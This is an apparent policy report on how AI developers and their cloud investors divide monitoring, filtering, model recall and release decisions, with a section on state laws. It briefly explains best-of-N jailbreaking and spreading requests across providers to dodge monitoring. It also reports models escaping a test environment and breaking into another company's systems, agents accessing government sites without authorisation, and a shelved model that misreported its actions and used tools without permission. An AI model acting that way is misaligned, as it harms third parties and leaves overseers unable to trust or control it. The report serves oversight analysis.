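| **2024** | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| **2025** | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| **First half of 2026** | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

The 2025 figure covers Amazon and Google, while the 2026 figure may also include Microsoft. In 2025 Amazon and Google received about 16% of what Anthropic earned through them.

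The share of Claude's use that partners monitor may be less than 48%. The reported figures combine customers whose requests Amazon or Google handles with customers who pay through a cloud marketplace for a service that Anthropic runs itself. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use, since some models cost far more than others.

### Who does each safety job

Someone has to write the system instructions, the standing text that tells a model how to behave in a particular product. Someone also has to run the filters that block harmful exchanges, record prompts and replies, look for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules.

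A business that builds its own app normally writes its own system instructions, whichever service it uses. The other jobs depend on the service.

| Route | Who runs the model | Real-time filters | Who keeps records and looks for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Platform on AWS** | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| **Claude on Amazon Bedrock** | Amazon | Anthropic's, plus Amazon's for child abuse images | Amazon, for the strongest models |
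| **Claude on Google Cloud** | Apparently Google | Anthropic's, plus Google's for child abuse images | Google stores the records; reviewer not stated |
| **Claude in Microsoft Foundry** | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI models on Azure** | Microsoft | Microsoft's, which customers can adjust | Microsoft |
| **OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock** | Amazon | Classifiers, origin not stated, plus Amazon's for child abuse images | Amazon, for flagged traffic |

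OpenAI's models on Azure are the clearest case of a separate set of checks. Microsoft hosts them in its own data centres and says they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft's filters check each prompt and reply, and its monitoring system looks for patterns of abuse. If the system finds one, AI reviewers and Microsoft employees may read a sample of the customer's conversations. Microsoft can then limit or suspend the account.

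Azure customers can change some of these protections. In late 2025 Microsoft let every customer choose how severe content had to be before the filters acted, but customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. With a separate approval, customers can stop the company from storing their conversations for human review, though automated review may continue.

If OpenAI improves the classifiers on its own service, Azure's customers may therefore not benefit. OpenAI could give Microsoft a copy of the new classifiers, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention such an arrangement. Azure isn't necessarily less safe, since Microsoft's filters could be stricter, but we can't learn much about what gets through on Azure by testing OpenAI's service.

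Microsoft's role is much smaller when it sells Claude through Foundry, the part of Azure that offers models from many developers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions of the service, one on Azure's computers and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates both and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. An answer on Microsoft's support site refers questions about harmful-content screening to Anthropic's documentation.

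Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, are available in Foundry only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft therefore doesn't need a copy of their weights before launch in order to sell them. It may still need some access before launch to check that its customers can connect.

Some customers dislike this arrangement. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. A cloud company can win such customers back by taking over the monitoring, which creates commercial pressure to move safety work away from the developer.

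For Google, the best evidence is a short passage in Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (the platform was formerly called Vertex AI). Google checks requests to Claude for images of child sexual abuse, and describes this filter as separate from the safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". So Anthropic's filters seem to come with the model, and Google adds one of its own.

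### One request, two services

Amazon's customers can buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs while Amazon handles sign-in and billing, or through Bedrock, which Amazon runs. Anthropic's document *Claude Platform on AWS* compares the two services, so readers can follow the same request through both.

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The request might be legitimate security work or the start of an attack. On Claude Platform, Anthropic's classifiers examine the request as it arrives. Anthropic then keeps the exchange for at least 30 days, and automated systems check it for misuse. If they flag it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

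Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have not permitted Amazon to review their content. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply. Amazon keeps each exchange for up to 30 days and runs its own automated checks, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon does not share the stored exchanges with developers.

Both services have filters, records and human reviewers, but the reviewers work for different companies. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5 and 5.1, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon's checks are therefore partly a safety measure that Anthropic has delegated to its investor.

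It is less clear how much Anthropic learns from them. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's rules for its strongest models, says that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including on partners' clouds. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon keeping the exchanges to itself. Amazon might send Anthropic alerts without the text, or suspend customers on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic already stores classifier scores separately from customers' prompts in Foundry, so alerts without the text would be technically possible.

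The records matter because some attacks are hard to spot in a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter may not flag any single version, but someone who could see the whole series would find it suspicious.

The two services differ more if the customer uses Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Bedrock does not keep these requests, whatever setting the customer chooses, while Claude Platform keeps them unless the customer has arranged otherwise. A slow attack on Opus 4.8 through Bedrock could therefore leave no conversations for either company to examine. Anthropic seems to accept this risk for models below its threshold for extra safeguards.

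Bedrock may also get new features later than Anthropic's own service. According to AWS, Anthropic's service usually gets them on launch day, while when they reach Bedrock depends on Amazon's "integration timeline". A new safeguard could also arrive late if it needed work from Amazon's engineers, though the documentation gives no example of this.

### How Amazon took over the reviews

Anthropic originally wanted to do this monitoring itself. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Bedrock's customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. AWS warned customers that this data would leave its "data and security boundary".

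Many customers had chosen Bedrock because model developers could not see their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted a German user who called the data-sharing rule a "deal breaker". The security researcher Chris Farris argued that it turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He also complained that Amazon had publicised the new feature but not the control that lets companies block it.

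Even Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

By October, Amazon's guide described sharing data with developers as a "legacy" setting. Customers who had chosen it could still use Fable, but Amazon did the reviews itself instead of sending their data to Anthropic. The guide gives no reason for the change, but the most likely reason is that customers objected. If so, commercial pressure did change a safety measure, by moving the reviews from Anthropic to Amazon rather than ending them.

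Customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are monitored less than the general rule requires, because until 31 December 2026 they can use Fable on Bedrock without Amazon keeping their data. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses it. But nobody would have the stored conversations needed to investigate a pattern of misuse.

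AWS (2026) said in September that Amazon and Anthropic built the programme together. The programme is meant to let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and Amazon also plans to let them manage the encryption keys. This could solve the privacy problem while preserving automated checks. But it also gives customers some control over evidence of their own misuse, so its value will depend on whether they can delete or lock that evidence before anyone examines it.

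### Who can switch a model off

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On Bedrock, however, Anthropic had to go through Amazon. It asked Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

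Anthropic's request reached Amazon on the day of the order, so a recall through a partner's cloud can start quickly. But Amazon had little reason to resist a request that followed a government order. If Anthropic wanted to withdraw a model because of a newly discovered danger, Amazon might disagree about the danger, and it would lose sales by removing the model. The published documents do not show whether Amazon would have to comply.

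Anthropic should be able to disable Claude in Foundry by itself, since it operates the service. OpenAI has less control over its models on Azure because Microsoft hosts them and holds a licence to them through 2032. OpenAI would probably need Microsoft's cooperation to recall a model, and the published terms do not mention a right to demand that cooperation.

### Copilot, Alexa+ and other products

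When an investor builds a model into its own product, it writes the system instructions. Microsoft decides how Copilot should behave, which files it can read and what actions it can take. These choices can create dangers that the developer never tested for. A model that only answers questions can give bad advice, but one connected to a person's email can also send a confidential document to the wrong address.

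Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, uses models from both Amazon and Anthropic. If it reaches Claude through Bedrock, as outside companies' products do, Amazon is both the customer and the company responsible for catching customers' misuse. Amazon's security staff may well be strict with its own product teams, but Anthropic would have difficulty noticing if they weren't, because it would not see the exchanges with Claude.

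Anthropic has kept some control over the products others build. Certain products may let their business customers use Fable without data retention, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. It is unclear whether Anthropic reviews the system instructions of investors' products or tests those products before launch. Such checks would catch more of the dangers that a new product introduces than another test of the model alone.

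### What the investors' own safety frameworks cover

Microsoft and Amazon have both published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and when they would hold one back. The first version of Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops, so it excludes Claude even when Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock or uses it in a product. The framework therefore does not commit Amazon to repeating Anthropic's tests for biological or cyber dangers.

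Microsoft's framework, published the same month, mainly covers Microsoft's own most advanced models. It is less clear whether those include a model that OpenAI trained and Microsoft then adapted. Microsoft described a second review of models such as GPT-4 in 2023, in which it tested them inside finished products. Such reviews add to the developer's tests, but there is little public evidence of how often Microsoft still does them or whether one has ever stopped a launch.

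Microsoft also tests whether models that customers have fine-tuned on Azure give harmful replies, and records only whether the customer may deploy the model. This fills a gap, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and OpenAI cannot test a version it never receives. But Microsoft's documentation does not mention expert assessment that might show a model had become better at helping someone make a weapon.

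Repeating all of a developer's tests would often be a poor use of time. If Anthropic has measured how well Claude can plan an attack, Amazon would probably learn more by testing how Claude behaves with Amazon's instructions and tools. Repeating a test is more useful when the developer's result is close to a danger threshold, or when there is reason to think the developer rushed it.

### Project Glasswing: investors or defenders?

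All four investor-partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it worried that wider access would make large cyberattacks more likely.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners.

| Already investors, or had pledged to invest | Other launch partners |
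|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Apple |
| Google | Broadcom |
| Microsoft | Cisco |
| Nvidia | CrowdStrike |
| | JPMorganChase |
| | The Linux Foundation |
| | Palo Alto Networks |

The first column lists the main companies that both invest in Anthropic and partner with it, and some companies in the second may have held smaller stakes. Nvidia had pledged to invest by then but seems not to have paid until November, when Broadcom also bought shares.

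Anthropic published one price for all participants, $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. It did not announce a discount or wider rights for investors. Participants were to use the model for defensive security work and share what they learned.

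Anthropic seems to have chosen partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation because billions of people depend on their software. Its backers also include several leading venture capital firms, according to Fortune, but none of those firms was a launch partner. If investment had been the main reason for access, we would expect some of them to have been included.

Anthropic's later choices fit the same explanation. It invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Their common feature was the harm that an attack on their software could do. After the expansion, the four investor-partners made up only about 2% of the organisations that had joined or been invited.

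Three of the four also distributed Mythos Preview. Participants could reach it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the project, as the model's launch date on Bedrock. If Amazon's engineers had the model earlier to install it, they would probably have had it as distributors of Claude even if Amazon had owned no shares.

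The investors could also have gained a commercial advantage from using the model for security. A Microsoft engineer who spends weeks using Mythos Preview to repair Windows will learn what it does well, which could help Microsoft plan products or improve its own models. Anthropic's stated purpose excludes using the model directly for product planning or model development, but engineers could still apply what they learned from the security work. Apple's engineers would gain the same knowledge, so this advantage does not depend on owning shares either.

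### The reported leak through a contractor

Restricting a model to trusted organisations protects the public only if nobody else can gain access. Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration, reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic.

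The group also had to find the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm in these statements that the group gained access, but the demonstration makes Bloomberg's account fairly convincing.

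None of these reports suggests that the leak came through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. The contractor had access to help with evaluation. More outside testing can create more ways for a model to leak, which is a good reason to control testers' accounts as carefully as investors'. The same applies to every organisation in Glasswing, since each adds employees and contractors whose credentials somebody could steal.

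### When a second set of checks helps

A second filter helps most when it is added to the first. Suppose Anthropic's filter misses 10% of one type of harmful request and a partner's filter misses 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2% of these requests would get past both. In practice the figure would be higher, because a disguised request is likely to get past both filters. Google's and Amazon's filters for child abuse images work alongside Anthropic's safeguards.

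Replacing one company's filter with another's gives no such benefit. If OpenAI's filter missed 10% of harmful requests and Microsoft's missed 20%, an attacker would use Azure. Even if Microsoft's filter were better on average, the attacker could try both services and use whichever was weaker for a particular kind of request.

Because each company keeps separate records, an attacker could also avoid detection by spreading requests among them. For example, if 200 similar requests trigger an investigation, an attacker could send 100 versions of a prompt through each of Anthropic, Amazon and Google without triggering one, though a company with all 300 on record would investigate. The attacker would need three accounts, and real monitoring systems surely do more than count requests. Even so, the companies could reduce this risk by warning each other about suspicious accounts, without sharing customers'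 conversations.

On present evidence, the gaps are probably larger for OpenAI's models than for Claude. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, applies its classifiers to its strongest models everywhere and requires human review on Bedrock. OpenAI has handed more of this work to Microsoft and Amazon, at least for customers who use its models through those companies' clouds. Either developer could measure the difference by sending the same few thousand known jailbreaks to every service that offers its model and publishing how many each blocked.

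## Can a developer delay a model its investors are waiting for?

OpenAI delayed one model in August 2026 and shelved another in September, even though Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into Copilot and Amazon sells them on its cloud. No investor has a known right to force OpenAI or Anthropic to launch a model. But both developers rely on their investors for computing power and access to customers, and no published contract protects a developer that delays a model for safety.

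### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. The corporation's managers make the initial decisions about a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for powerful models, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

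In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had resolved any safety concerns. This became a formal commitment in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's planned restructuring.

OpenAI's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot sit on that board. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before making any important change to the committee's authority. These conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney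 General (2025).

OpenAI also accepted an unusual rule that requires its directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety or security issues. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If Microsoft warned that a six-week delay would ruin a Copilot launch, for example, the directors could not count Microsoft's losses as a reason to release the model.

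The rule applies to directors and committee members, but managers usually set the testing schedule. A manager could shorten a test to meet a partner's deadline without consulting the board. OpenAI has also not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

Critics disagree about how much the foundation's powers matter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, partly because the foundation can halt a release. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

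In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee can slow a launch, though it is unclear which models were delayed, for how long, or whether a partner was waiting for any of them.

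The committee may lack the means to use its power well. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI promised the attorneys general a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions, but has not published the contract.

The foundation can also replace the corporation's directors, but most of those directors sit on both boards and would be voting on themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, made this criticism in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* when Kolter was the only director who sat on the foundation's board alone. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, raising the number of foundation-only directors to two out of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Two other directors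 appointed that summer run companies that are significant OpenAI customers and may want new models quickly.

A more basic limit is that the committee oversees only OpenAI and the companies it controls, not Microsoft. The committee could probably stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a new model, but if Microsoft already had a copy, the committee might need Microsoft's cooperation to keep it out of a product. The 2025 commitments do not mention copies held by partners, although Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing before OpenAI released the model.

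Halting a release also cannot prevent harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

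Anthropic relies mainly on control over who sits on its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

This leaves investors with very little formal power. If every other shareholder wanted Anthropic to launch a model sooner, the founders could outvote them. Amazon and Google generally cannot vote. Their shares usually gain votes when sold to an unrelated buyer, but the founders would still have a majority.

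The founders can therefore protect a delay, but only if they want one. The Trust could replace directors who ignored a danger, but that would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week. The prospectus's summary of the Trust's powers does not include a right to halt a particular model, which OpenAI's committee has.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees agreed. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

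Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. On paper, this protects a delay less than OpenAI's rule does, because OpenAI's directors must ignore those financial interests. Anthropic's directors can still decide that safety matters more. Delaware law protects directors of public benefit corporations if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it, so an investor would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over a model that Anthropic held back because of a serious danger.

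### What investors can do about a delay

The known rights of investors give them ways to hear about a delay and object to it, but hardly any way to prevent it.

| Right | Who has or had it | Could it prevent a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-voting shares** | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, in Anthropic | No |
| **Capped stake** | Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | No; the cap limits the investor |
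| **Right to consult managers** | Amazon and Google, in Anthropic, as of 2024 | No, but they could object |
| **Board observer** | Microsoft, at OpenAI, until July 2024 | No, but it could learn of a delay early |
| **Veto over "Major Decisions"** | Microsoft, at OpenAI, under the 2019 agreement | Only if a launch date counted as one |
| **Stake of about 27%** | Microsoft, in OpenAI, as of October 2025 | Probably not; the foundation appoints the directors |

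Microsoft's stake may give it slightly more influence than the table suggests. The California memorandum gives the foundation "sole" power to appoint the corporation's directors but does not use that word for removing them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though the foundation would choose the replacement.

An investor without votes can still put pressure on a developer that needs its computers. If a delay annoyed Amazon, it could offer Anthropic worse terms in the next contract, give the newest chips to another customer, or promote a rival's models on Bedrock, though it could not simply switch off machines that Anthropic had already contracted to use. Anthropic might hurry a launch to avoid such retaliation even if Amazon never complained. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though the CMA found that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing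 had affected which companies OpenAI could work with.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It owns a large share of the company and has built data centres for it, so punishing Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's investment. Anthropic can also turn to Google or Microsoft for at least some of its computing.

Anthropic could easily afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised revenue by 20%, holding it back for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales, a little over 1% of the roughly $130 billion it had on hand. A year's delay would cost far more, especially if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

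Computing power is the tighter limit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more, so it has to stay on good terms with the few companies that can supply computing power at that scale.

### Two delayed models at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best public test of whether a developer can make its partners wait.

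| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra has "critical" hacking abilities, and expands its tests |
| **18 August** | OpenAI pauses some work on models because of safety concerns |
| **3 September** | Microsoft begins offering GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI releases it |
| **Late September** | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
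| **28 September** | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **13 October** | GPT-6.1 Sol, a related model, is available in Microsoft Copilot |
| **20 November** | Microsoft adds GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra to Copilot |

The first delay affected a model that OpenAI's partners were about to sell. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the release, Sam Altman said that meeting OpenAI's safety standards had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

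Microsoft offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of customers from launch day, according to its Azure blog post *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026). Amazon made the model generally available on Bedrock the same month (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Microsoft must have prepared before the launch, so the delay very likely held up its plans too. It is still unclear when Microsoft received the model or what date it had been working towards.

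OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and scrapped its release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

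The second fault would matter a lot in a product like Copilot, which can access a company's email and documents. Microsoft could have limited the model's tools, but it could not easily have made the model honest about what it had done.

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release it. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November.

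None of these accounts mentions whether Microsoft or Amazon already had GPT-6.1 Astra, but Microsoft had probably at least planned for it. *GPT-6.1 Sol is now available in Microsoft Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) reported that Astra's sibling, Sol, was in Copilot Chat and on its way to Word, Excel and PowerPoint only 15 days after Astra was shelved. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced both of the next pair of models for Copilot at once. Microsoft may well have intended to do the same in October but received only one of the two.

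Microsoft may also have had a copy of the model already. OpenAI shelved the model days or weeks before the planned launch, and a partner that planned to host it would normally have started installing it by then. But OpenAI might have planned to use the model only in its own products at first. If Microsoft did receive the weights, the published terms do not show whether it had to delete them or could keep them for research.

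The shelving shows that OpenAI can withhold a nearly finished model that a large investor probably expected, but not that doing so is usually easy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so Microsoft and its customers already had a very capable model. OpenAI was also under unusual public pressure. It had recently admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a less trustworthy model that week could have harmed OpenAI more than shelving it.

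OpenAI's managers may have made the decision themselves. Zeff attributed it to concerns researchers had raised during internal tests, and the reports do not mention an order from the Safety and Security Committee. So the case is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to wait than that the committee could force a delay.

### When OpenAI kept technology from Microsoft

OpenAI has also resisted giving Microsoft access to its methods. In March 2025 The Information reported on a video call from the previous autumn. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted to know why OpenAI had not provided documentation on how its o1 model worked through a problem before answering. He thought OpenAI was not keeping its agreement with Microsoft.

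Microsoft could already offer o1 to Azure customers, so the reported dispute was over trade secrets about how o1 was built, not access to the model. In October 2025, the companies put confidential methods of this kind under separate, shorter-term rights. The episode suggests that a developer can hold back technology its investor believes it has paid for, at least for a while, but safety does not appear to have been OpenAI's reason for refusing.

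A second dispute concerned Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool. OpenAI agreed to buy it for about $3 billion in 2025. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology, although their agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot competed with Windsurf. The purchase fell through in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology.

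Microsoft's rights therefore had some force, since OpenAI evidently could not buy the company and refuse to share its technology. But these were rights to obtain technology, and Microsoft did not demand that OpenAI launch anything in either dispute. If OpenAI had trained a dangerous model and wanted to keep it from everyone, Microsoft's right to a copy would have been a bigger obstacle than any right over the launch date.

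### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic tells buyers in its prospectus that profit is not its only aim. Its stated public benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, so a shareholder could not claim to be surprised if the company held back a lucrative model for safety.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus is much less forthcoming about what Anthropic might have to give up for safety. In this reading, Anthropic plays down the danger of advanced AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices because it wants to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If so, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep developing its models.

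According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but says broader measures to control the pace of AI development need to apply to the whole industry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

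This argument applies much better to a long pause in training than to a delay in releasing a single unsafe model. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a year, its rivals might overtake it. But if Anthropic waits four weeks to repair a model that helps people break into computers, the public is safer from that model during those weeks, whatever OpenAI does.

Anthropic was also willing to give up some sales by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. Investors that were also its partners could still use the model for security work, which may have made the restriction easier for them to accept.

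### Contract terms that would protect a delay

A contract could make it easier for a developer to delay a model. The most useful terms would cover the launch, the funding and any copy of the model the partner already has.

| Term | What it would do | Closest published term |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety exception to parity** | Let the developer launch first on the service it can monitor best | None |
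| **Funding dates that move with testing** | Stop a safety delay from causing a missed payment | None |
| **No use before approval** | Keep the partner from launching a model that the developer's safety staff have not cleared | "Appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's post-AGI models |
| **Right of recall** | Make the partner disable or delete its copy on request | None |

A parity clause can prevent a developer from releasing a model in stages. Suppose Anthropic wanted to offer a risky model for a month only on its own platform, where its staff can investigate suspicious use directly. A strict parity clause would force it to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time or withhold the model from everyone. A safety exception would allow the month of closer monitoring.

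The same exception could help OpenAI with Microsoft, whose 2026 agreement normally gives Azure OpenAI's models before other clouds. If OpenAI thought another cloud had better safeguards for a particular model, it could release the model there first only if Microsoft consented or decided not to support the model.

Funding deadlines could move in a similar way. If a developer had to reach a revenue target by 31 December to receive an investment, and its safety committee held back a model for 45 days, the deadline would move to 14 February. The developer would still have to reach the target, but it would gain nothing by skipping the tests.

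Investors would worry that a developer with disappointing sales might invent a safety problem to get more time. The contract could extend the deadline only by the number of days between a written decision to stop the release and a written decision to allow it, up to a set maximum. It could also require someone with no stake in the payment to make those decisions. OpenAI's committee chair or an outside evaluator that both companies had chosen in advance might qualify.

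A right of recall would matter most for OpenAI, because Microsoft hosts its models and holds long-term rights to them. The contract should say that the right applies even if the partner disagrees that a model is dangerous.

No public deal contains a safety exception to parity, a funding date that moves with testing or a right to recall a model for safety. Private contracts may contain some of these terms. *Not For Private Gain* cites reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI would then probably have to file its main Microsoft agreement with regulators, which could show when Microsoft receives each model and whether OpenAI can refuse to hand over one that has failed its safety tests.

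## Does safety law treat an investor's early access as a release?

California law probably treats early access as a release if the investor is building a product, but not if it is only testing the model. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording in laws that take effect in January 2027. European Union law depends mainly on whether a model has reached the EU market, so an investor could build with an unreleased model in the United States for months before the developer had to give European regulators a full safety report. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on how these laws apply to investors.

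If early access counts as a release, OpenAI has to publish its safety results by the time Microsoft's engineers start building Copilot features with a new model. Otherwise it can wait until launch day.

### How California defines "deploy"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations), counting any later fine-tuning. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. Because it measures computing power rather than danger, a very capable model that needed less computing would fall outside all three laws. The examples below assume a model above the threshold.

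Under the law's definition, a developer deploys a model when it gives a third party access to it for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving access to one outside company is enough, even without a public launch. The only exception is access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The law does not define "third party", but Microsoft and Amazon almost certainly qualify, since neither controls the developers it has invested in. If Microsoft's search team builds with an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI has probably deployed that model. Google's search team may create identical risks by building with an unreleased Gemini model, but Google owns its developer outright, so this is probably internal use and Google's public report can wait until launch.

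### Testing a model, building with it and trying it on users

Safety testing falls most clearly within the exception. Microsoft's red team attacked GPT-5 before launch to evaluate it, and the same work today would be covered. The tester does not have to be independent, so an investor that will profit from the launch qualifies as easily as METR does.

The case is different when an investor uses early access to build a product. Suppose OpenAI gives Microsoft a model six weeks before launch, and Microsoft's engineers connect it to Word and Outlook. They are combining the model with other software to develop Copilot, rather than developing the model itself. On the most natural reading of the law, OpenAI has deployed the model and owes its report.

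OpenAI could reply that product engineers also find faults, which helps it develop the model. But the exception depends on the "primary" purpose of the access, so this is hard to argue if 40 engineers are building features and only five are looking for faults. OpenAI might have a stronger case if it gave those five separate access and claimed the exception only for them. The law does not specify whether the purpose that counts is the developer's or the partner's.

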